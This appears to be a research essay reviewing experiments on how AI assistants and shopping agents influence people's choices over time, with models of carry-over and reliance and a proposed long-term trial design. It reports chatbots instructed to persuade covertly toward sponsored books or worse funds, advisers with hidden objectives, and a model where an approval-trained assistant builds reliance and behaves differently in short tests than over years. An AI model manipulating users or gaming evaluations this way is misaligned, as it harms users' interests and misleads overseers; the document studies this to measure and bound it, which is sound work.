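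The agent could also change the recommendation without mentioning it, by influencing which measure the analyst picks. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but yield per operating cost by only 2%. With a threshold of 3% to 4%, an analyst who uses yield per hectare will probably recommend a rollout, while one who uses yield per operating cost will probably recommend ending the service.

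An exploratory analysis suggests that this happened. The agent's preferences on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The difference is only about ten analysts, and the researchers hadn't planned the test in advance, so the exact figure is uncertain.

When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so an agent's preferences in ordinary use are not random. Suppose many teams use an agent that always favors the same options, and each team follows it on 86% of decisions, independently of the others. About 55% of teams (0.86⁴) would make all four analytical choices the agent favors, compared with 6% (1 in 16) if each team were equally likely to pick either option. Anyone comparing the teams' reports might mistake this agreement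 for independent confirmation.

The real figure would probably be lower than 55%, because the trial's agent had instructions to argue for one side. Other features of the trial may also have made the effect unusually large. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, so they had little basis for deciding whether costs or hectares mattered more. Nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, but a 72-point difference is too large to depend on small choices in the analysis.

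Expertise may protect people more when an answer can be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study doesn't establish that delegating caused the errors. Checking for errors would not have helped the cooperative's analysts notice the agent's influence, because both options were defensible.

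### A chatbot that promotes books

A shopping experiment helps separate persuasion from the way an assistant arranges options. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalog to receive afterwards. The researchers randomly labeled a fifth of the books as sponsored.

One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. A second used a chatbot that put sponsored books first in a row of suggestions but described them neutrally. For the remaining groups, the chatbot also had instructions to persuade people to pick a sponsored book. One of these groups got a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label. In another, the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing.

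Someone who ignored the promotion would still pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The third column of the table corrects for this using the earlier formula for chance agreement, with k = 5.

The last column measures how well people could identify the promoted books. Each person's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion, and the column gives the average score.

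| Group | Picked a sponsored book | Choices settled by promotion | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 9% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 52% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 44% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 26% | 9.5% |

The persuasive chatbot's 61.2% and the search page's 22.4% differ because of both the interface and the persuasion. In the placement-only group, which used a chatbot that put sponsored books first without persuading, the figure was 4.4 percentage points higher than with the search page, which could be chance. Persuasion added another 34.4 points, so nearly all of the effect came from what the chatbot said about the books.

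The chatbot didn't preselect a book in any group, so this result doesn't mean that a chatbot's default would have little effect.

The label and warning lowered the share of people picking a sponsored book by 5.7 points. Salvi and colleagues describe this as no significant reduction, but given the margin of error, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. Hiding the persuasion made it much less effective, though it still raised the share by 13.8 points compared with placement alone. Only 14.6% of people exposed to the hidden persuasion noticed any bias. An operator that wanted to influence people for years might accept a smaller effect on each choice so that fewer users notice.

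The chatbot was influencing a choice with very low stakes, since most people valued the book they chose at less than a dollar. After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1 instead, and in every group more than 60% took the dollar. In a pilot with a $2 offer, almost everyone took the money.

People whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. It could also mean that the books were all worth about the same to people, so people lost little by switching. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1.2 in the search group, but most people who had kept a book still wanted it.

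### Choosing a worse fund

The index fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues had a clearer cost, because one fund always paid less. Someone invests an amount x in each period. The provider takes a fixed commission β from each purchase and a fraction α of the final value, so the investor receives:

(x − β) × (1 − α) × G

G depends on the market but is the same for both funds, so the better fund is always the one with the higher value of (x − β)(1 − α). Suppose fund A charges $2 per purchase and 5% at the end, and fund B charges $6 and 2%. For someone investing $100 each time, A is better, because 98 × 0.95 = 93.1 and 94 × 0.98 = 92.1. For someone investing $200, B is better, by 190.1 to 188.1. Few people will do this calculation, so an adviser can help or mislead them.

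The 53-point difference didn't shrink when the researchers presented the chatbot as an assistant from the investor's own bank and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice. Disclosure did little to protect people, as with the "Sponsored" label.

The researchers also tested human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor picked their assigned fund. The bank's chatbot was 9.9 percentage points more effective than ordinary people at promoting the better fund and 13.6 points more effective at promoting the worse one. Human advice therefore had a contrast of roughly 30 points, which is still large. Participants who said they worked as financial advisers were closer to the chatbot in effectiveness but didn't match it.

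It is less clear why the chatbot was more persuasive. It wrote longer messages than the human advisers but used similar arguments and made clear recommendations about as often. When GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts, it scored the chatbot's advice as more persuasive, and those scores accounted for a considerable share of the difference between the chatbot's influence and the human advisers'. But the chatbot also ran on GPT-5 mini, so the scores may reflect the model's bias toward its own style.

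People can also stay satisfied with an assistant that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives results from the 233-person experiment with hidden objectives, which appeared in PNAS in September. Advisers with a hidden objective shifted preferences toward worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and 20 in emotional ones, such as a fight with a close friend. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Participants rated options in imagined situations, so the experiment didn't measure what they would have bought or done. The results still suggest that an operator can't rely on satisfaction scores to detect bad advice.

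### After the conversation ends

All of these experiments measured what people chose during or right after a session. For an assistant that people use in daily life, what they do later matters more.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a longitudinal trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice.

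The 75% figure suggests that people sometimes act on a chatbot's advice outside the conversation, but it doesn't measure the chatbot's influence, because some people would have done the same thing anyway. People may also say they followed advice when they only meant to. To measure influence on later actions, researchers would have to compare how often people took a specific step, such as booking an appointment, when the chatbot had recommended it and when it hadn't.

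*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial that measured people's activity objectively, using wearable devices. For four weeks, 54 people used one of two versions of an exercise app, assigned at random. Both versions included goals, weekly plans, activity tracking and notifications. One also had a chatbot coach called Beebo, which discussed people's circumstances with them and used what it learned to write their plans and notifications.

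Both groups became more active, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled. The coach produced no clear advantage, even though people who had it spent more than five times as long in the app. The people with the coach did come to enjoy exercise more, believe more strongly in its benefits and judge themselves less harshly when they missed a goal.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on activity, and Jörke and colleagues didn't design it to detect one. They suggest that the changes in attitude might lead to more exercise later, but they can't test that with four weeks of data. The increase in both groups can't clearly be attributed to the app either, because there was no group without it and people who join an exercise study may become more active anyway.

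People with the coach completed a slightly higher share of their planned workouts but were no more active overall. As in the gym trial, the number of plans completed would be a misleading measure of influence.

Both versions had plans and notifications, so the trial measured only the effect of adding a conversational coach, not the effect of an assistant that provides all three.

### When the assistant makes the choice

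If a user asks an agent to buy milk, anything on the shop's page that affects the agent's choice, such as a preselected brand, also affects which milk the user gets.

Halimeh and colleagues measured how strongly agents respond to defaults. Their 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each bought groceries for a meal with friends. For each of six items, such as bread or coffee, the shop offered two products. For one group of agents, the shop preselected one of the two. The researchers switched which product was preselected, so if the default had no influence, the agents should have kept it half the time.

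Agents usually kept the preselected product, but less often when they reasoned more. They kept it 92% of the time with reasoning turned off, a contrast of 84 percentage points, and 86% of the time with reasoning set to high, a contrast of 72 points.

The effect of defaults varied widely between models. Reasoning almost eliminated it in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which kept the default 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 always kept the default. Each company's smaller model generally responded more strongly to defaults than its larger one.

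Reasoning had the opposite effect on another nudge. When the shop labeled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category, agents picked it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with high reasoning. More reasoning may lead an agent to give more weight to a label that seems informative, so users can't count on a more deliberate agent to resist every kind of influence.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares agents directly with people. The researchers' software, ABxLab, changes a web page just before an agent sees it. The agent looks at two similar products and puts one in the basket. The researchers added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the pages, and also studied the effects of price, customer ratings and the order in which the agent saw the products. They ran more than 80,000 trials with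 17 models.

Thirty people were given the same choices as the agents. The added lines changed a person's chance of picking a product by an average of 9.9 percentage points. Price changed it by 9.4 points, ratings by 5 and order by 4. Agents often responded three to ten times as strongly as people, with some effects above 90 points.

These experiments probably overstate how often an agent would buy something its user doesn't want. Neither the grocery agents nor the agents in ABxLab's main trials had information about what the user liked. If an agent has no reason to prefer one loaf of bread over another, keeping the preselected one is sensible. An agent that knows its user needs gluten-free bread should be much harder to influence. The tests also used models that are no longer the newest, and the models differed enough that newer ones may not behave the same way.

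The effect on a person depends on how much they delegate. Suppose an agent makes a share d of someone's purchases and the person never checks them. If a shop's default has a contrast of a on the agent and h on the person, its contrast across all purchases is:

d × a + (1 − d) × h

The difference between opposite defaults is 72 points for the agent and averages 27 points for people. For someone who delegates 30% of purchases to the agent, the shop's default would therefore make a difference of 0.3 × 72 + 0.7 × 27, or about 41 points. That is 14 points more than if they did all their own shopping. This is only a rough guide, because the figures for the agent and for people come from different settings. Checking the basket would reduce the effect, but only if the person noticed and cared which brand it contained.

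Delegating shopping to AI agents also makes influence more uniform. Shoppers differ in how closely they look at a page, so a preselected brand affects only some of them, whereas agents running on the same model may nearly all keep it. To save money, the company that runs the assistant can switch to a smaller model or reduce its reasoning without telling anyone. Either change could give shops more control over what users buy, even if the company doesn't intend that.

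### What researchers have tested so far

The table sorts the main experiments by the channel of influence, the stakes and how long they lasted.

| Experiment | Channel | Stakes | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm data analysis | Default and persuasion | Fictional client | About an hour | 72-point contrast |
| Books, placement only | Order of a list | Usually under $1 | One session | 4 points more than search, could be chance |
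| Books, persuasion | Persuasion | Usually under $1 | One session | 34 points more than placement only |
| Index funds | Persuasion | Payment in an experiment | One session | 53-point contrast |
| Personal advice | Persuasion | Real personal problems | Weeks | 75% said they followed it, effect unknown |
| Exercise coach | Conversation added to plans and notifications | Real exercise habits | Four weeks | No clear gain in activity |
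| Grocery agents | Default acting on the agent | Simulated purchases | One purchase | 72- to 84-point contrast |

The largest effects come from short experiments with low stakes. The longer trials also measured a different kind of behavior, so their smaller effects don't show that an assistant's influence fades with time. Exercising more takes much more effort than picking one book instead of another. Google's 60-day trial, with its gain of 4% to 5% in daily steps, also measured a behavior that takes effort. A fair test of duration would follow one kind of choice from the first session to the hundredth.

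The biggest gap in these experiments is in testing defaults, which had some of the largest and longest-lasting effects in retirement plans and electricity contracts. Yang's experiment with the swapped cancellation letter comes closest to testing a default that an assistant sets without arguing for it, but it involved only one letter. None of these trials had an assistant set defaults for the same people over months, either for small purchases or for decisions as important as a pension or an insurance policy.

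The trials of reminders and planning prompts haven't tested an assistant that reminds users about some of their tasks but not others, or one that asks for a plan, books the time and follows up. Persuasion has been studied more, but only in single sessions where the assistant's preference is randomly assigned. Over repeated sessions, people might learn to discount an assistant that keeps pushing the same brand, or they might stop questioning it.

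The shopping experiments with agents had no human users, so researchers don't know how often people would notice that an agent had accepted a shop's default, or how many would bother to return the product.

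## An upper bound on an assistant's influence over time

Without long trials of assistants, any estimate of their influence over a year has to draw on shorter ones. A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

changed decisions per year = decisions per year × share the assistant touches × effect per decision × share of the effect that lasts

An assistant touches a decision if it reminds the person, asks for a plan, sets a default, recommends an option, or stays silent when the person was counting on a reminder. The last number allows for gains that later disappear, for example because people would have acted anyway a few months later.

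Suppose an assistant sends each user one prompt a week, and each prompt has the 1.4-percentage-point effect of the average government nudge. If all of the effect lasts, the formula gives 52 × 1 × 0.014 × 1, or about 0.73 extra actions per person per year, which adds up to about 728,000 across a million users.

### Low, middle and high cases

Nobody has measured these inputs for an everyday assistant. In the table, "assumed" marks a guess, and "borrowed" marks a figure from a study of something else.

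| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 100 (assumed) | 1,000 (assumed) | 5,000 (assumed) |
| Share the assistant touches | 10% (assumed) | 30% (borrowed) | 80% (borrowed) |
| Effect per decision, in points | 0.5 (borrowed) | 1.4 (borrowed) | 72 (borrowed) |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 20% (borrowed) | 67% (borrowed) | 80% (borrowed) |
| Changed decisions per user | 0.01 | 2.8 | about 2,300 |
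| Changed decisions per million users | 10,000 | 2.8 million | 2.3 billion |

The 30% and 80% come from Anthropic's estimate that people working with its coding agent make about 70% of the decisions about what to build and 20% of the decisions about how to build it, leaving the rest to the agent. The effects per decision are the median and average effects of government nudges and the coding agent's 72-point contrast.

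In the low case, the share of the influence that lasts is roughly what remained of the gains from vaccine texts and automatic retirement saving. The middle case uses the fall in acceptance of automatic savings increases, from 43% for the first increase to 29% for the third. The high case uses the share of Swiss households still on the green tariff in year six.

The high result is about 230,000 times the low one. The effect per decision accounts for a factor of 144, the number of decisions for 50, the share touched for 8, and persistence for 4. A company could count the decisions its assistant touches from its own records, but it would need a randomized trial to measure the effect on each.

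The high case assumes that people follow an assistant's lead on groceries as readily as analysts followed it on statistical methods, so it is not a forecast. The 72 points are also the difference between two opposite settings, so the effect compared with having no assistant might be half as large. The formula also gives a choice of bread the same weight as a choice of pension.

Multiplying averages can also make the result too low. Suppose half of a person's decisions are small purchases, where the assistant is involved in 90% of decisions and shifts the choice by 30 percentage points. The other half are major decisions, where it is involved in 10% and shifts the choice by 1 point. Multiplying the averages, 50% and 15.5 points, gives an estimate that the assistant changes 7.8% of all decisions. The correct figure is 13.6%, because the assistant is involved most often where it has the most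 effect.

### When effects carry over

The formula treats each decision separately, but a prompt may also change what someone does next time. A person who goes to the gym this week because of a reminder may be a little more likely to go next week without one.

Let e be the effect that each period's prompt adds, and let r be the carry-over, the fraction of one period's change in behavior that is still present in the next. The effect is e after one period, e + re after two, and e + re + r²e after three. If e and r never change, it settles at:

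e/(1 − r)

If a weekly prompt adds 1.4 points, the effect settles at 2.8 points when r is 0.5 and at 14 points when r is 0.9. When r is 0.99, the formula gives 140 points, which is impossible because no more than 100% of people can act.

The formula fails because it assumes that every prompt adds the same amount, even when there is hardly anyone left to influence. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoids this in a model of how people come to rely on an AI adviser. Reliance is the fraction of behavior that follows the advice, and it changes like this:

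next reliance = (1 − δ) × current reliance + η × (1 − current reliance)

δ is the fraction of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance. Each message can change only behavior that doesn't already follow the advice, so growth slows as reliance rises. Reliance settles at η/(η + δ), which can approach 100% but never exceed it.

The same idea can put a ceiling on the effect of prompts. If H is the largest share of people whose behavior the prompts could change, the effect settles at:

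e/(1 − r + e/H)

The table compares the results for e = 1.4 points. Its last column uses the permit example, in which only 20% of people intended to renew but would have failed to.

| Carry-over per week | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 12.3 | 8.2 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 58.3 | 17.5 |

The ceiling has little effect on the result when carry-over is low, but largely determines it when carry-over is high. Finding out which case applies takes a long time. With a ceiling of 100%, the effect after eight weeks is 7.6 points if r is 0.9 and 10.3 points if r is 0.99, even though it eventually settles at about 12 points in the first case and about 58 in the second.

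### Measured carry-over

Few studies directly measure how much of an effect lasts after an intervention ends. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, report an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in which they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. During the three weeks of payments, the paid group used social media 56 minutes a day less than the control group. Six weeks after the payments ended, the difference was still 12 minutes a day, or 21% of the original effect.

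If the effect faded by the same fraction each week, about 77% of it carried over from one week to the next. At that rate, the total effect of a weekly prompt that adds 1.4 points each time would level off at about 6 points. This estimate may be too high for most of what an assistant does, because social media use is more habit-forming than paying a bill or booking a check-up.

Other results on how long effects last vary widely. Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology*, entered about half of 10,000 Indian children using a reading app into a contest with books as prizes. In the 12 weeks after the contest, those children read 75% more stories than the rest. By contrast, Johnson and Lewis found in field experiments that display ads had little effect after they stopped running. In the four weeks after a campaign, the advertiser's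 site gained only 6% as many extra visitors as during it.

Carry-over also depends on the length of the period, so a figure is meaningless unless the period is stated. A value of 0.9 per week is about 0.63 per month and 0.004 per year. *Generalizing What Is Known About Temporal Aggregation and Advertising Carryover* attributes decades of inconsistent findings about how long advertising works to this kind of problem. After adjusting for it, the review put the typical duration at six to nine months. If 90% of the effect has faded by then, weekly carry-over is 0.92 to 0.94, and an effect of 1.4 points a week would level off at about 17 to 24 points, before allowing for a ceiling.

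Advertising shows how small an accumulated effect can be. *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2025) pooled 538 estimates and corrected them for publication bias and other problems. On average, spending 10% more on advertising raised sales by 0.008% in the short term and 0.3% in the long term. The overall estimate was less than a fifth of earlier ones.

Any error in the starting effect also affects the long-run figure. With a carry-over of 0.9 and no ceiling on the effect, the 8.7-point average from academic journals would settle at 87 points, compared with 14 for the nudge-unit average. A reader who relied on the journal average would conclude that a weekly prompt can control almost everyone.

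### Four patterns over a year

Carry-over is one way for repeated effects to combine. The table shows four possibilities for 52 weekly prompts, starting from an effect of 1.4 points. The 5% rates are assumptions.

| Pattern | Effect in week 52, in points | Extra actions in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up: each prompt works once, with no carry-over | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Levels off: 90% of the effect carries over each week | 13.9 | 6.0 |
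| Cancels: each prompt is 5% weaker than the last | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reinforces itself: each prompt is 5% stronger than the last | 16.9 | 3.3 |

All four patterns look the same after one week, but by the end of the year the number of extra actions differs by a factor of more than 20. The self-reinforcing pattern is still speeding up then and would pass 100 points after about 88 weeks, so it too needs a ceiling.

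The evidence is mixed on whether prompts keep working over time. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of a chatbot that coaches people to be more active, reports that users may lose interest in the chatbot's suggestions over time. But Behavioral Scientist's *Are Repeat Nudges Effective?* describes a trial in which repeated prompts seemed to work on organizations that were late with their taxes.

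### Do small effects matter because they accumulate?

Psychologists have argued about this for decades, starting with baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variation in whether a batter gets a hit comes from differences in skill. He assumed that major league players average 0.270 hits per at-bat, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The share of variance due to skill in a single at-bat is then:

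0.025² ÷ (0.27 × 0.73) ≈ 0.3%

The median guess among 61 psychologists and graduate students at Yale was 25%. Yet skill matters in baseball. Over a season of 550 at-bats, a strong hitter who gets a hit in 32% of them will have about 55 more hits than a weak one who gets a hit in 22%. Luck averages out over that many attempts, so skill accounts for about 64% of the variation in season totals.

The statistician James Hanley objected in a 1986 draft reply that there was less of a paradox than Abelson thought. A single yes-or-no outcome is inherently hard to predict, so even an important cause will appear to explain only a tiny share of the variance.

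*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) extended Abelson's argument to everyday life. It described an imaginary new college student whose agreeable personality correlates at 0.05 with the success of each social encounter, roughly the difference between success rates of 47.5% and 52.5%. At 20 encounters a day, she would have 550 in less than a month, and her popularity should then be as noticeable as a batter's skill at the end of a season. *Small Effects* (Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, 2021) went further and called small effects the indispensable foundation of psychology.

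In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues replied that researchers had begun to treat every small effect as important. They found that 31 of the 48 papers citing Götz and colleagues did so to justify the importance of an effect, and none considered any argument against it. They wanted researchers to name the mechanisms that would make an effect grow in real life and those that would shrink it. An effect may shrink because people get used to a stimulus, push back against it or return to their usual state, just as their happiness often returns to its usual level after good or bad news. Primbs and colleagues (2022) likewise warned that the case for small effects could become a blanket justification for any finding.

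The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Abelson wrote that the importance of a small effect depends on whether it accumulates in practice, and Funder and Ozer listed cases in which effects level off, reverse or speed up. The two sides mainly disagree about what to assume when nobody has measured the effect of repetition. Anvari and colleagues are right that a researcher can't establish that a small effect matters just by imagining many repetitions. A company that says its assistant is harmless because users will get used to it needs measurements for the same reason.

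Baseball is also a special case because every hit counts toward the same total. Over 550 decisions, an assistant that nudges people toward many different brands may have little overall effect on any one company's sales. If it nudges them toward the same retailer every time, the effects add up for that retailer.

A single user may never notice even a consistent push. If the push were as strong as the average government nudge, 550 prompts would raise a person's expected number of actions from about 95 to 103. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 9 in either direction, so the user couldn't detect the push from their own history. Across a million users, the same push would produce 7.7 million extra actions, and the variation due to chance would be negligible by comparison.

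### The argument for a bound

Nudge trials can put an upper bound on an assistant's influence only if three premises hold. The trials must resemble what the assistant does, the effects of different nudges must not multiply when the assistant combines them, and people must notice and opt out before its influence grows very large. If all three hold, the assistant's influence on a decision should be no more than the sum of the effects that trials have found for each nudge.

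#### Do the trials resemble an assistant?

Most trials tested one message or one setting, chosen in advance by a company or agency. These trials are a fair match for an assistant that sends a text about a tax deadline, but a poor match for one that discusses the deadline, finds the form and fills it in.

The same technique can have different effects in different populations. Anvari and colleagues describe American marriage programs based on research with middle-class couples. When the government ran them for poorer couples at eight sites, the results were positive at one site, null at six and negative at one. According to the abstract of *Scaling Nudges*, many promising interventions also have much smaller effects later. These examples suggest that trials could overstate what an assistant would achieve.

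Trials of AI advice also have conflicting results. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. For every extra point of distance between a person's first choice and the recommendation, 0.925 points remained after revision. People seem to have mostly kept their own choices, whereas the analysts in the farm experiment usually followed the agent. An estimate based on only one of these experiments would be badly wrong for the other.

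#### Do effects multiply?

*COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* describes three ways two nudges can interact. Their combined effect may be larger than the sum of their separate effects, smaller than the sum but larger than either alone, or smaller than either alone. The paper calls the evidence very limited.

A field experiment combined two mailings to households about electricity, one comparing a household's total use with that of its neighbors and the other asking people to cut back at peak times. Boston University's *Do nudges crowd each other out?* reports that the effects were "perfectly additive". The vaccine passport paper describes what appears to be the same experiment as finding more than the sum, so later papers can misreport even a clear result as evidence that nudges multiply each other's effects. Howley and Ocean (2022), in *Can nudging only get you so far?*,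 tested two nudges in a survey experiment with 1,800 farmers and found only limited signs that one weakened the other.

None of these experiments combined a reminder with a default, the pairing whose effects seem most likely to multiply. Suppose that none of 1,000 users would look at their insurance options without a reminder, and that 200 look after getting one. With the reminder alone, 20 of them buy policy A. If policy A is also preselected, 80 buy it. The default alone has no effect because nobody sees it. An assistant that controls both when people face a choice and what the default is can constantly combine nudges like this.

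The premise is reasonable for two messages about the same action, because they often influence the same people. It is unreliable when one nudge brings people to a decision and another determines its outcome.

#### Do people notice and opt out?

An assistant has much less influence over time if people mute it. Suppose a fixed share q of the remaining users mutes it after each prompt. The average user then gets 1/q prompts, and if each prompt has an effect e, the total effect per user is e/q. At the Danish charity's rate of 0.49% per email, the average user would get about 204 prompts. If each prompt raised the chance of acting by 1.4 percentage points, together they would cause about 2.9 extra actions per user, however many years the assistant runs. The real figure would probably be higher, because the most easily annoyed people mute it early and the rest stay longer.

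This limit works for reminders because people can see them. It is much weaker for a default that nobody looks at or advice that people think is honest. None of the analysts in the farm experiment guessed that the agent's preferences were assigned, and a "Sponsored" label did little to protect book buyers. Research reviewed in *Annie, Are You Okay?* found that people can come to rely more on an AI while their trust in it stays the same, so a company that surveys users about trust could miss the change.

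Using an AI can also make people more likely to use one again. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next conversation. They chose right after the first conversation, though, so the preference might not have lasted.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a medical trial that followed people for longer, gave some patients access to a chatbot that stopped working after their appointment. Three to six months later, the chatbot still affected the tests they received, although they didn't visit a doctor any more often than other patients. They may have kept asking for different things or using other AI tools.

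Time spent with an AI doesn't always change people. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the kind of chatbot conversation people were assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may have been for other reasons.

Opting out is therefore a real limit on messages that annoy people, but not a safe assumption for an assistant that people like.

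### Steering people against their wishes

Most nudge trials encourage people to do something many of them already want to do, such as save money or turn up in court. The measured effects may therefore overstate what an assistant could do if it worked against its users.

This objection is strong for reminders and planning prompts, which work mainly on people who already want to act. It is much weaker for defaults and persuasion. Some people stayed on Bing despite preferring Google, and others chose the worse fund on the investment chatbot's advice. An assistant can also work against people by withholding reminders.

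Other differences could make trials understate an assistant's influence. People may trust a letter from a city agency less than an assistant that has been right about their calendar for a year. An assistant is also there for every decision, including those made late at night when people are tired, while most trials test one occasion. Trials of new users also miss the reliance that builds up over time.

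An assistant can also push millions of people in the same direction at once. When separate advisers each favor a different restaurant, their effects largely cancel out. But if one assistant favors the same restaurant for a million users, a 1.4-point effect sends it 14,000 extra customers, and some competitors may close, leaving nonusers with fewer choices too. A trial that compares users with nonusers in the same city can't measure this, because any closures affect both groups.

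Influence can also spread between people. Anvari and colleagues cite an experiment with 61 million American Facebook users in which messages about voting affected both the recipients and their close friends. An estimate that counts only the people who got the message leaves out the people they influenced.

### Which figures are upper bounds

A true upper bound has to hold even if the assistant is unusually persuasive. Very few of the figures above meet that standard.

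| Figure | Status |
|---|---|
| 0.73 extra actions a year, and the low, middle and high cases | Estimates |
| Long-run effect, e/(1 − r) | Estimate, since e and r can both change |
| Sum of the effects of separate nudges | Bound only if nudges don't strengthen each other |
| Share of people who would not otherwise act | Bound on how far the assistant can raise the share who act |
| Number of times people chose the favored option | Bound on how many of those choices the assistant caused |
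| Number of decisions the assistant touches | Bound on how many decisions it changes directly |

The last three bounds follow from arithmetic. In the middle case, the assistant is involved in 300 decisions per user each year, so it can't directly change more than 300. If 180 of a user's choices matched the option the assistant favored, it can't have caused more than those 180, which a company can count without a control group. The estimate for the same case was 2.8 lasting changes, so these bounds are 60 to 110 times larger. They are safe because they assume almost nothing, but that also makes them little help in predicting what an assistant is likely to do.

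They also cover only direct effects. A meal-kit subscription that the assistant recommends can change a year of grocery shopping, even if the assistant plays no part in any other purchase. The share of people who would not act without the assistant can also rise as people come to depend on it to remember for them.

In Oberman's model, the current rate at which people follow advice is an exact limit on how far the adviser can shift behavior in one round. But the limit rises if the adviser's own messages raise that rate. A company might check at launch that users follow 10% of its assistant's suggestions and conclude that the assistant has little influence. If users follow 60% a year later, the 10% figure no longer limits the assistant's influence. Oberman proves that no bound based only on the rate at launch can rule out an almost total loss of control over a long enough relationship.

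The model also shows when an assistant trained to win approval gains by building reliance. In one example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units now and raises reliance by 0.01, which adds a little approval in every later round. Later approval counts for 5% less with each round. The first such message adds back 0.097 units over a 15-round conversation and 0.102 over 16 rounds, so it is worth sending only in the longer one. The exact threshold depends on invented numbers, and Oberman calls the equation for reliance "deliberately a caricature". Still, the example illustrates how the same assistant could behave well in short tests and differently with users it talks to for years.

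A limit can hold over time if something outside the conversation enforces it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping both the size of each shift in a person's preferences and the total over a period. Without a cap on the total, weekly shifts of 1 point could add up to 52 points in a year, while a yearly cap of 10 points would stop them after ten weeks. But a cap on preference shifts would miss a default that changes what people do without changing what they want.

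Oberman finds that a fixed cap on how much people follow an assistant's advice limits the control they can lose from then on, but doesn't undo what has already happened. If an assistant has talked someone into a ten-year contract, capping its influence the next day doesn't release them from the contract.

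## How to design an evaluation of influence that builds up

A one-session trial measures an assistant's effect on someone who has barely used it. Two assistants with the same effect in that session can have very different effects a year later, depending on how much of the effect carries over from one session to the next. Measuring the first session more precisely won't reveal this difference.

Internet companies have faced this problem with advertising. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) warned that the effect measured during an experiment doesn't always predict the final effect, once users have changed their behavior in response. The early effect can even be the opposite of the final one. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that makes its results worse. People search more at first, which looks like success, but more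 of them eventually leave.

A short trial can greatly underestimate an effect that builds up. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, spent 21 months varying how many ads nearly 35 million listeners heard on the music service Pandora. People who got more ads listened less, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month trial would have found. In a second Pandora trial, with more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize, while the effect on paid subscriptions stabilized in under six months.

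These figures don't apply directly to assistants because, unlike ads, a good assistant doesn't annoy people. But they suggest that a trial of influence should run for at least a year, and that researchers shouldn't stop it just because one outcome has leveled off.

### Choosing the decisions

The trial needs decisions that come up often, matter little and have two defensible options. Examples include which of two similar supermarkets to order from and whether to exercise in the morning or evening. If neither option is better, the assistant can push people toward either one without harming them.

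As Herdagdelen and colleagues point out, most research on overreliance counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Those counts require a right answer, which the opposite-settings contrast doesn't need.

The assistant can favor an option by preselecting it, by reminding the user only about that option or by asking when they plan to do it. Researchers should use a second random draw to choose among these methods each time, so that they can compare them. The assistant shouldn't argue for the option, or the trial will measure persuasion as well.

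People may be easier to influence when they don't care much about a choice. A trial of supermarket choices can show whether influence builds up and how fast, but it may overestimate the influence on pension choices. If researchers asked people beforehand how strongly they prefer each option, they could check whether the effect is smaller among those with strong preferences.

### Assigning people to groups

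The trial randomly assigns each user to one of five groups.

| Group | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Favors the same option all year, chosen by one coin flip per user |
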